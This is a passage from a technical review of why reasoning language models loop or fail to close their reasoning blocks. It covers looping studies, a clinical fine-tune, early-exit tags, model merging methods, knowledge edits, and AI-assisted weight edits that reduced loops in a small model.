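Many outputs that reach the limit are loops, and reasoning models are especially prone to them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models AIME problems and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 words or word pieces occurred at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose reasoning it had learned from, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that looping comes largely from what the student failed to learn.

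Their explanation starts with a choice between a hard step forward and an easy step back. Suppose the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and otherwise returns to an earlier point. The right way forward depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible moves is correct. The lowest loss it can achieve comes from splitting the 70% evenly:

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{back}}}{n} = \frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14 \;<\; 0.3 = p_{\text{back}}$$

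Moving forward is still more likely overall, but going back is now the single most probable move. Greedy decoding takes it every time.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which a small transformer had to navigate a branching graph. With five branches, greedy decoding mostly looped between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have worked in 20%. When they shortened the branches, which made the right move easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

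Loops also appeared in a second version of the task that had no hard step. The training data covered the five branches evenly, but the model learned slight preferences among them. These stayed much the same each time it returned to the junction, so it kept trying the same wrong branch. Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling.

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a model on data in which one example in a thousand was a pure loop. The model behaved normally at first, but the longer it had been looping, the closer the probability of another round came to 1. Web text contains some repeated passages, so a large model could learn the same behavior from it. In the stopping formula, $p_t$ shrinks as the loop goes on, so waiting longer doesn't help. Sampling eventually fails to break the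 loop too, because with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, a repeated token with a probability of 0.97 is the only one the program can choose.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked at loops inside large models. Their LoopBench has 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished repeated digits from repeated statements, and only the second kind was much more common in reasoning models:

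| Model | Type | Repeated digits (%) | Repeated statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pretrained-only | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0 | 36.0 |

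Only the Qwen3 pair compares a model with the one it was trained from, but the pattern fits the idea that training on long reasoning, with its frequent backtracking, teaches models the kinds of steps they repeat in loops. These rates come from problems chosen to provoke loops. On AIME 2025, the same models looped on at most three of 30 problems.

Duan and colleagues also grouped the sentences of looping outputs by the model's internal state. The states began to cycle before the wording did, so the model was already repeating ideas in different words. Just before the text began to repeat, sentences that opened with "But" or "Wait" became unusually frequent and received more of the model's attention. Once the repetition began, attention concentrated on the start of the text and on the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are themselves a repetition, they make another copy more likely.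 This correlation comes from two models, and nobody changed the attention to see whether the loop would break.

The two papers report different results on whether model size affects looping. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less often, with rates of 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping, although their rates for the distilled Qwen models fell from 62% to 56% to 50% as size increased. Their rates for Qwen3 stayed near 30% from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Size may matter mainly when small models learn from reasoning that they can't fully follow.

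Raising the temperature breaks many loops but does not correct the learning errors. In a version of the graph task whose training examples sometimes tried a wrong branch, outputs at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Some programs penalize tokens already used, but Zhang and colleagues found this useless for their byte model, because all the common bytes appear within a few steps and the program then penalizes them all together. Editing the weights directly can also reduce loops, as Kundu's edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B did.

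### Clinical models that never closed their reasoning

Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) show in *MamaReason* how an unclosed block can make a fine-tuned model look less capable than it is. They adapted Gemma 4 31B to maternal and child health in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on 10,122 worked cases and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 short case descriptions. They tested both versions on 434 cases in 217 pairs. The cases in each pair are similar but differ in details that can change the diagnosis, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right.

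Each model could write up to 3,000 tokens under greedy decoding. The supervised version gave no usable answer in 93 cases and the reinforcement-trained version in 94. None of these 187 outputs closed its reasoning or contained the end-of-turn marker.

| Outputs without a usable answer | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the limit, or within one token of it | 90 | 92 |
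| Shorter, ending in an exact loop | 3 | 2 |
| Closed the reasoning | 0 | 0 |

Only five outputs clearly ended in exact loops, but many others repeated themselves more loosely. Of the 75 failed outputs from reinforcement-trained models with a stated diagnosis, 35 settled on that diagnosis at least twice in the last 500 tokens of reasoning. Only 15 of the 340 successful outputs did so.

Adewuyi and colleagues recovered a usable answer in every case by ending the reasoning from outside and giving the model up to 512 more tokens to fill in a fixed JSON form.

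| Share of pairs correct (%) | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Reasoning, first attempt only | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| Reasoning, with answer recovery | 60.8 | 63.6 |

Reasoning seemed to make the models worse when only the first attempt was scored, but it made them better once the missing answers were recovered. Most of the recovered answers were already in the text. When the reasoning stated a diagnosis, the recovered answer matched it in 58 of 75 supervised cases and 67 of 75 reinforcement-trained ones. Recovery could also change the diagnosis. In one case it replaced juvenile arthritis with the correct answer, osteosarcoma. In another it left out the cause of a haemorrhage, which made an acceptable diagnosis incomplete.

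A higher token limit would probably have helped little. With reinforcement training, 102 outputs had no answer after 2,000 tokens, and only eight of those had one by 3,000. In a separate run with a higher limit, 17 of 204 unanswered outputs gave an answer between 3,000 and 4,096 tokens.

A likely cause is that supervised fine-tuning cut off the longer training examples. The teacher model could write worked cases of up to 2,048 tokens, but fine-tuning had a limit of 1,024 tokens per example. If the training code truncated longer cases, they taught the model to reason without finishing. This remains a guess because Adewuyi and colleagues say they could not fully reconstruct the template and loss masking of that run. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for length or repetition, so a model could repeat a correct finding without losing any reward. But the failures were just as common before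 that stage, so the reward didn't create them. The main comparison also leaves out the original Gemma model, which might have had the same problem with these prompts and this limit.

### Why an inserted closing tag may not work

Inserting a closing tag to end the reasoning block does not always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, used two methods that monitor a model's reasoning and insert the tag once the answer seems settled, then let the model continue. In many outputs, the model kept reasoning after the inserted tag, wrote a second closing tag and only then answered. The experiments by Ballon and colleagues suggested that models move on to an answer after an inserted tag, but they measured only the next token.

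The table gives the share of outputs with a second tag, averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks. DEER and DynaSoR are the two early-exit methods.

| Model | DEER (%) | DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The low rates for Qwen3-14B fit Ballon and colleagues' result for the same model. When the models ran without interruption and closed the block themselves, a second tag never appeared. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the rate of second tags also depended on how much reasoning the inserted tag had cut off. It was low when the tag removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. The text between the two tags also read like reasoning and often used "Wait", which almost vanished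 after the second tag. Software that splits the output at the first tag would show this text to the user as part of the answer.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model paid too little attention to the inserted tag. Attention weights come from scores that the model turns into shares of the total. They added a constant $\alpha$ to the tag's score for every later token, in every layer and head:

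$$\tilde{s}_{i,\text{tag}} = s_{i,\text{tag}} + \alpha$$

Setting $\alpha = 4$ multiplies the tag's attention weight relative to the other tokens by about 55 ($e^4$). For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under DEER, the share of outputs with a second tag fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Raising attention to the token just before the tag instead made the problem worse, so the effect depends on attention to the tag specifically.

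Inserting the tag twice worked nearly as well, with second tags in 4.4% of outputs and no change in accuracy. Blocking the model from writing another tag did not work, because the regenerated tag is a symptom of unfinished reasoning. The model kept reasoning without the tag, answers grew to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

Attention doesn't explain every case. QwQ-32B wrote another closing tag in 60.3% of outputs even when Koh and colleagues skipped its reasoning altogether. Under DEER, extra attention lowered the model's rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues think this model has learned to write the tag at that point.

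The extra reasoning can also be useful. When the 14-billion-parameter model carried on after the tag on MATH-500 problems, its accuracy was 91.9%. When raised attention made it stop, accuracy on the same problems fell to 79.8%, probably because the tag had come before the model had done enough reasoning to answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar ceiling with their pilot byte model. Forcing the reasoning closed at a limit raised its GPQA score from 48.0% to 60.6%, or 120 of 198 questions. Three versions of the method all scored 120, compared with the original model's 170, even though every output now closed its reasoning.

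## Merging models: when combined weights break the reasoning format

Merging changes a model's weights without training it on examples, so no loss term trains the model to produce think tags or end tokens. Whether the merged model keeps the reasoning format depends on how the two sets of weights combine.

People often merge models because reasoning models follow instructions poorly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 55.5% on IFEval, compared with 70.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it averages 64.8% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 47.3%. Adding the Instruct model's task vector to the reasoning model might combine their strengths. This takes about a minute, whereas Huang and colleagues needed two hours to fine-tune the reasoning model on a few hundred examples.

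The instruction-tuned model writes no reasoning block, so adding its task vector makes the merged model more likely to answer directly. When Huang and colleagues added the whole task vector, the merged model left out the closing think tag in 6.4% of its IFEval outputs.

### Why unrelated weight changes still interfere

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the two kinds of training had changed the weights in similar directions. For each weight matrix, they took the 16 strongest output directions of each task vector and averaged the cosines of the angles between the two sets. This average is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. It was below 0.1 for almost every matrix in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

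The low similarity is less reassuring than it looks, because it is roughly what one would expect from two unrelated changes. Two random sets of 16 directions would have a similarity of about 0.06 in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of the 7-billion-parameter model.

Even changes at exact right angles can interfere, because a layer multiplies its weights by an input. Take a layer with two inputs and one output. Suppose reasoning training changed its weights by (0.5, −0.3) and instruction tuning changed them by (0.3, 0.5). These changes are perpendicular, since $0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0$. Now suppose the layer receives the input (1, 0) at the closing think tag. Adding the instruction-tuning change shifts the output there by

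$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3$$

This sum depends on the angle between the added change and the input, not the angle between the two weight changes. Huang and colleagues prove a general version by counting dimensions. The predictions at the tags depend on so many directions in weight space that a task vector would almost never avoid all of them by chance.

### Removing the part that affects the tags

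RAIN-Merging removes the part of the task vector that acts on the inputs at the tags. In the example, that is the first component, so (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). The remaining change doesn't affect the output for (1, 0), but it still shifts the output for (0, 1) by 0.5, so it can affect how the layer handles other words. The set of changes with no effect on the chosen inputs is called the null space.

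In a real model, the method first runs the reasoning model on 150 worked examples from maths, code and science. At the opening and closing think tags, it records the input to each attention and feed-forward matrix. Let the columns of $H$ be the recorded inputs for one matrix, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the task vector would make to it. The projected change is

$$\Delta^{\perp} = \Delta\left(I - H(H^\top H)^{+}H^\top\right)$$

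where $I$ is the identity matrix and $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists even when some columns are redundant. For every recorded input $h$, $\Delta^{\perp}h = 0$. Two tags in each of 150 examples give at most 300 inputs. In a matrix that takes 3,584 numbers, they rule out no more than about a twelfth of the directions.

The second stage scales each part of the projected task vector by how strongly it responds to instructions. It uses 365 IFEval prompts with correct responses, in which another model has marked the instruction and the parts of the response that the instruction governs. For each attention head, $a$ measures the attention from the governed words to the instruction and $b$ the attention from the other words of the response. The scaling factor is

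$$\alpha = \frac{a - 10b}{1 + b}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

The method scales the change to each feed-forward matrix by the average factor of the heads in its layer, then adds all the scaled changes to the reasoning model. No factor can exceed 1, so scaling can only shrink parts of the task vector. The scaled changes still have no effect on the recorded inputs, so this step doesn't undo the projection.

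### What the KL bound assumes

Huang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the merged model's predictions at the tags can move. Let $d$ be the change in the token scores at a tag. The argument combines two inequalities:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le c\,\lVert d\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert d\rVert \le C_1\lVert \Phi\Delta\rVert + C_2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi\Delta$ is the change in the layers' outputs for the recorded inputs. The projection makes it zero, so the KL divergence grows at most with the fourth power of the size of the weight change. The paper gives $c = 1/8$, but a small change to two equally likely tokens can produce a divergence of about $\lVert d\rVert^2/4$, so $c$ should be 1/4. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the exact value.

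The second inequality needs stronger assumptions. Activations must stay bounded, and the token scores must respond smoothly to changes in the weights. The layer outputs at the tags must also capture the whole first-order effect of the merge. This is doubtful in a transformer because attention at the closing tag draws on every earlier token, and the projection doesn't protect the layers' outputs for those tokens. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown, so a developer can't use the bound to predict how many tags a particular merge will lose.

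The measurements are better evidence. On 150 held-out reasoning examples, the KL divergence at the tags was 0.1224 for the plain merge and 0.0065 for RAIN-Merging. On IFEval, the share of outputs without a closing tag fell from 6.4% to 0.0%. The second stage may have contributed to this drop, because it makes the weight change smaller.

### Scores before and after merging

Huang and colleagues compared RAIN-Merging with eight other merging methods and with supervised fine-tuning. Task arithmetic is the plain addition described above. SLERP and Karcher average the weights along curved paths, while TIES and DARE discard part of the task vector. ACM, LEWIS and AIM set how much of each part to add based on the model's activations on sample text.

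The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter pair. The third column averages scores on three other instruction benchmarks (CELLO, InfoBench and ComplexBench), and the last averages scores on maths, science questions, code editing and creative writing.

| Model or method | IFEval | Other instruction benchmarks | Reasoning and general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 70.4 | 47.1 | 43.3 |
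| Reasoning model | 55.5 | 40.3 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.5 | 39.3 | 49.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.4 | 41.1 | 49.6 |
| SLERP | 59.0 | 41.6 | 51.0 |
| Karcher | 62.1 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| TIES | 58.6 | 42.3 | 52.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 60.8 | 41.6 | 51.5 |
| ACM with TIES | 59.3 | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| LEWIS with TIES | 60.4 | 41.5 | 51.7 |
| AIM with TIES | 62.8 | 41.8 | 53.1 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.2 | 43.1 | 55.6 |

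RAIN-Merging scores highest among the merges in every column, but its IFEval score is hard to trust because its scaling factors come from IFEval prompts. On the other instruction benchmarks, it gains 2.7 points over the reasoning model, while TIES gains 1.9.

The improvement in reasoning also comes mostly from a few questions. Average maths accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.8%, but the average gives a 30-problem competition the same weight as GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. Solving seven more problems across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 accounts for 3.6 of the 4.0 points gained. The result is good evidence that the merge did not harm maths performance, but only weak evidence that it helped.

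The plain merge's average maths score fell by only half a point, to 64.2%, so a developer who looked only at maths scores would probably miss the lost tags.

Leaving out one stage at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes:

| Version | Average of four instruction benchmarks | Reasoning and general |
|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 46.6 | 54.9 |
| Attention scaling only | 47.6 | 52.4 |
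| Both | 48.1 | 55.6 |

Without the projection, reasoning and general ability fell by 3.2 points and instruction following by 0.5. This ablation compares only scores, so it doesn't show how many closing tags attention scaling alone would preserve.

The two 7-billion-parameter models also don't share an immediate ancestor, because the reasoning model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned model comes from the general Qwen2.5-7B. For pairs that do share one, the method also raised IFEval scores, from 58.4% to 63.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 71.4% to 76.7% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

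On MathIF, the merged 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem and met its constraints in 20.5% of cases, up from 12.6%. Its maths accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from following more constraints.

### Leaving out contested weights

RAIN-Merging adds a filtered change to nearly every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers. *ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts which individual weights each model may change. Starting from the pretrained-only model, it merges reasoning models with models specialised in safety, biomedicine or finance.

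To choose the weights, they measure how sensitive each model's loss is to each weight, using the average size of the gradient on sample data. From the specialist's task vector, they select the 5% of weights with the largest gradients. From the reasoning model's, they select the 5% with the smallest, because adding only those weights to the pretrained-only model restored much of its reasoning, while adding the ones with the largest gradients made it collapse. If both models claim a weight, neither gets it, and it keeps its pretrained value. With $M_r$ and $M_t$ as masks that are 1 for the remaining selected weights and 0 elsewhere, the merged model is

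$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_B + \lambda_r(\Delta_R \odot M_r) + \lambda_t(\Delta_T \odot M_t)$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the specialist's task vector and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. Unlike the null-space projection, this rule doesn't treat the think tags separately. It would protect them only if the weights behind them were among those selected for reasoning.

The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter safety model merged with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

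| Model or method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 69.4 | 9.3 |
| Reasoning model | 87.2 | 31.3 |
| Linear average | 50.4 | 45.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 26.0 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 2,420 |
| DARE | 0.5 | 505,970 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 9.3 |

The TIES and DARE models had perplexities in the thousands or higher, so they had lost far more than their format. They also scored almost perfectly on HarmBench, a test of harmful replies, because its classifier did not flag their incoherent text as harmful. The linear average scored below both of its parents on GSM8K. Some of that loss could be due to format, but Yang and colleagues' main results give accuracy and not the share of valid reasoning blocks.

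TIES doesn't always break the reasoning model. When Huang and colleagues used it on the same one, the merged model scored 91.4% on GSM8K. They started from the reasoning model's weights, whereas Yang and colleagues added both task vectors to the pretrained-only model. Much of the collapse may have occurred because the models Yang and colleagues merged lacked a common ancestor. In the 14-billion-parameter family, whose reasoning model comes from the general Qwen2.5 model, the TIES and DARE merges had normal perplexities of 6.8 and 6.3.

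The published figures may also contain errors. Each of the seven merged models has the same MATH-500 score in the safety and biomedicine tables, although the specialist models differ. ReasonAny's harmfulness score on one safety test is 1.19 in the main comparison but 0.84 in the ablation. These results therefore only weakly support excluding contested weights, and none of them is directly about the reasoning format.

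### Changing the mixing weight

A developer can also blend a direct-answer model and a reasoning model in any proportion:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{direct}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, varied $\lambda$ for two pairs of Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. None of the blends broke down, although the models in each pair are unusually far apart. Their weights differ by 7.9% of the size of the direct model's weights in the smaller pair and 3.8% in the larger, compared with about 0.6% in two successful merges of ordinary fine-tuned models.

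Accuracy and output length rose slowly at first, then sharply between about 0.6 and 0.7. For the 30-billion-parameter pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63, while scores on the harder HMMT 2025 competition did not improve substantially until about 0.69. Some blends, such as the larger pair at 0.7, were more accurate than the reasoning model and produced shorter outputs. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes three stages of reasoning behaviour and reports that a well-chosen plain blend can outperform more elaborate merges.

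Creative-writing scores fell at some mixing weights. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a mix of direct and reasoning styles, because human readers did not find the writing itself worse. They also mention stray think tags but do not count them.

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) blended DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers directly. Both models have 671 billion parameters. The researchers began every reply with an opening think tag and counted how often the blended model produced the closing tag. Blends with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually did, and those with a smaller share generally did not.

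A gradual change in weights can produce such a sudden switch because the model converts token scores into probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the closing tag's score minus that of the highest-scoring other token rises evenly from −20 to 20 as the R1 share goes from 0 to 1. The tag's probability would then be 2% at a share of 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.6.

Klagges and colleagues describe all their blends as functional, which is true of their benchmark scores. But if a reply lacks the closing tag, software that relies on the tag could treat the whole reply as reasoning. The test exaggerates this problem for blends close to V3, which might never have opened a reasoning block if the test hadn't forced them to.

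The safe range for one pair of models may not suit another. *Ada-R1* (2025) reports that a simple merge of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model gave 94% of its maths answers without extended reasoning, compared with 2% for the long-reasoning model. The merged model's accuracy was 81% on the answers without extended reasoning and 68% on the rest. The test for extended reasoning was whether an answer contained typical reasoning words, so the results can't show whether the reasoning tags were intact.

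A merged model can produce broken think tags even when the reasoning model has a large weight in the merge. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model whose developers gave the reasoning model a weight of 0.8. Simple merging could still produce malformed or unclosed think tags, though the report doesn't give a rate, and the developers trained the merged model further to reduce these errors.

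## Direct edits to weights: what they break and what they repair

Unlike merging, which changes almost every weight in a model, a direct edit changes a small, chosen set. An edit meant to change a single fact can stop a reasoning model from using its output format, but editing a few thousand weights has also made a model that got stuck in loops finish its answers.

### Knowledge edits on an image-and-text model

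In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The model writes its reasoning between think tags and its answer between a second pair of tags. In one example, it sees a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM in Mexico City, and the edit was meant to make it answer "Brasenose College, Oxford". The researchers made one edit at a time and reset the model before the next.

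The comparison covered six methods. Plain fine-tuning and LoRA train the model on the new fact. WISE trains substitute weights in a side network and sends some questions through it. GRACE keeps its edits in a lookup table and changes the model's internal activations when a question matches an entry. LiveEdit adds small low-rank modules. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

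| Method | Outputs in the valid format (%) | Looping or garbled outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| WISE | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| GRACE | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| LiveEdit | 53.9 | 1.5 |
| IKE (fact in the prompt) | 85.5 | 0.0 |

The paper describes IKE as fully preserving the format but doesn't give the unedited model's rate. If that rate was close to 100%, the extra text in IKE's prompt was enough to lower it. If it was about 85%, LiveEdit lowered it by roughly 30 points. The missing baseline matters much less for the first four methods, because the model produces the format most of the time under IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged.

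However, the zeros do not prove that the reasoning disappeared. An output must contain both pairs of tags to pass, so a model that reasoned normally but left out the answer tags would also score 0%. The paper's "Grounded Success" measure requires the right answer and reasoning that explicitly relies on the edited fact. After LoRA edits, Vision-R1 scored 73.4% on this measure when the question came with a new photograph of the same subject, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of reasoning. The language model that did the grading may have accepted reasoning outside the tags, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

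Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to Vision-R1's earlier training, in which rewards for correct formatting tied the tags closely to the way the model generates text. They argue that edits give later layers activations that did not occur during that training. None of the experiments tests this explanation. One possible test would be to edit a similar model that had learned its format without such rewards.

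A simpler explanation for much of the loss may be that the edit targets in VLKEB, the dataset behind these tests, are bare names. Training a model to put a name straight after the question penalises the opening think tag, just as training on chemistry answers without reasoning did. Testing an edit whose target includes a reasoning block would help distinguish the two explanations. The missing block can't be the only cause, though, since it wouldn't make 68% of WISE's outputs loop or turn to nonsense.

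CRANE, the paper's proposed method, keeps edited facts in a searchable store and adds the relevant one to the prompt. The model learns to use these facts first from 6,000 worked examples and then through reinforcement learning with a format reward. The trained model produced the valid format in 99.9% of outputs, compared with 86.2% when training omitted the worked examples. But Huang, Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the result doesn't show that the method would preserve the format of a model like Vision-R1.

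### How tests of knowledge edits hid the failure to stop

The usual test of a knowledge edit would not have detected any of this. It uses teacher forcing, which supplies the answer's preceding tokens, so the model never writes any reasoning. As a result, every method scored close to 100% on Vision-R1. When the model wrote freely about the UNAM photograph, it identified the building in its reasoning and rejected the edited fact.

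The same kind of test also hides a failure to stop. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Who won the first Nobel Prize in physics?", with the target answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A teacher-forced test checks the model's prediction for each token of the name, supplying the correct earlier tokens whatever the model predicted. The test ends at the last token of the name, so a model gets full marks even if it would go on to write the name over and over, as one edited model did.

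Yang, Sun and colleagues measured the effect by changing one part of the test at a time. They edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions, with each edit applied to a fresh copy. Two of the five methods work by changing selected feed-forward matrices. ROME adds a matrix of rank one to a single layer:

$$W' = W + uv^\top$$

As with a merge, this changes the layer's output for every input that is not orthogonal to $v$, not just for the fact being edited. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, while FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

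The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded. The first two score columns measure success by counting matching tokens. For the other score columns, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer.

| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation, cut to target length | Same, judged | Natural stopping | Natural stopping, with a task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 52.8 |
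| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

Most of the inflation in these scores came from cutting the output at the length of the correct answer. Teacher forcing alone added little, except with WISE. FT-M always produced the right words, but four times out of five it then generated text that made the answer wrong.

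"Natural stopping" was a lenient standard because the output ended at a full stop or a line break, not only at an end token. The edited models still often repeated the answer or continued it into a longer statement. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the target "April 1st" and then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

The edits may not have caused all of these failures, because Llama-3-8b is a pretrained-only model and the paper gives no stopping rate for the unedited version. Adding a task instruction before the question also raised FT-M's score under natural stopping from 20.2% to 52.8%, although it lowered the score with the output cut to length from 100% to 75.1%. For the four methods that still worked with the instruction, scores were 17 to 37 points lower under natural stopping than with the output cut to length.

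Instruction-tuned models are affected too. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer freely from a normal prompt, the six methods tested averaged 38.5% on questions the model had previously got wrong. Each method scored above 90% under the older test.

Repeated editing causes a different kind of damage. After 1,000 consecutive MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8b scored zero even under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens, so the problem was no longer just what the model wrote after its answer. The model also failed every unrelated question. FT-M falls in between, with 92.5% under teacher forcing, 22.9% when the model answered freely, and only 0.4% on unrelated questions.

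### An edit that removed a loop

Knowledge edits damage stopping by accident, but *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports an edit that deliberately improved it. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could have the model answer up to 10, 25 or 50 batches of practice problems, which the study calls forward passes.

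The model's main problem was that it tended to loop until it ran out of tokens. Astra used 50 passes to trace the loops to one direction in the model's internal vector. The feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 were writing that direction.

Each of these blocks contains 3,584 units. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output column $w_j$, the block adds $\sum_j a_j w_j$ to the internal vector. Astra chose 64 columns in each of the two layers and subtracted the loop direction $u$ from them:

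$$w_j' = w_j - c_j u$$

If $u$ has length 1 and $c_j = u^\top w_j$, the unit no longer writes along $u$, and its effect in all other directions is unchanged. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Kundu repeated the experiment on the same model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude could analyse and edit the weights in an isolated Python session, but could not run the model there, train it or use gradients. Each pass ran 64 practice problems through the original and edited models. Claude also received average activations from every layer. The original post doesn't mention Astra receiving these, so Claude's task may have been easier.

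| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | MATH-500 answers at the limit (%) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original study | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 | – |
| Astra, 10 passes | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 | – |
| Astra, 25 passes | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 | – |
| Astra, 50 passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 | 131,072 |
| Unedited, Kundu | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 | – |
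| Claude, 10 passes | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 | 18,519,147 |
| Claude, 25 passes | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 8,192 |
| Claude, 50 passes | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 | 6,144 |

The two studies found improvements of similar size but differed on the effect of extra passes. Astra's edits barely helped with mathematics until it had 50 passes, while Claude exceeded Astra's best MATH-500 score with 10. Each row comes from a single editing session, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

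### Three numbers behind 6,144 weights

Claude saw the loops in its first batch of practice answers, most of which repeated sentences beginning with "Wait". In all three sessions it acted on the model's final output instead of removing an internal direction.

In its smallest edit, from the 50-pass session, Claude multiplied three sets of weights by fixed factors. It used 0.68 for the 1,024 weights of the final normalisation, which is the last step before the model computes its token scores. It used 0.7 for the vectors of four variants of "Wait" and 1.25 for the vector of the closing think tag. Each token's vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed $1{,}024 + 5 \times 1{,}024 = 6{,}144$ weights.

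A token's score is the product of its vector and the model's final internal vector, so scaling the token's vector scales the score. Suppose "Wait" has a score of 10 and the closing tag a score of 8. The token changes alone lower the first to 7 and raise the second to 10. The tag was two points behind and is now three points ahead, and the model closes its reasoning where it would have started another round. (Multiplying a negative score by 0.7 would raise it instead, so the method depends on these scores being positive where the choice arises.)

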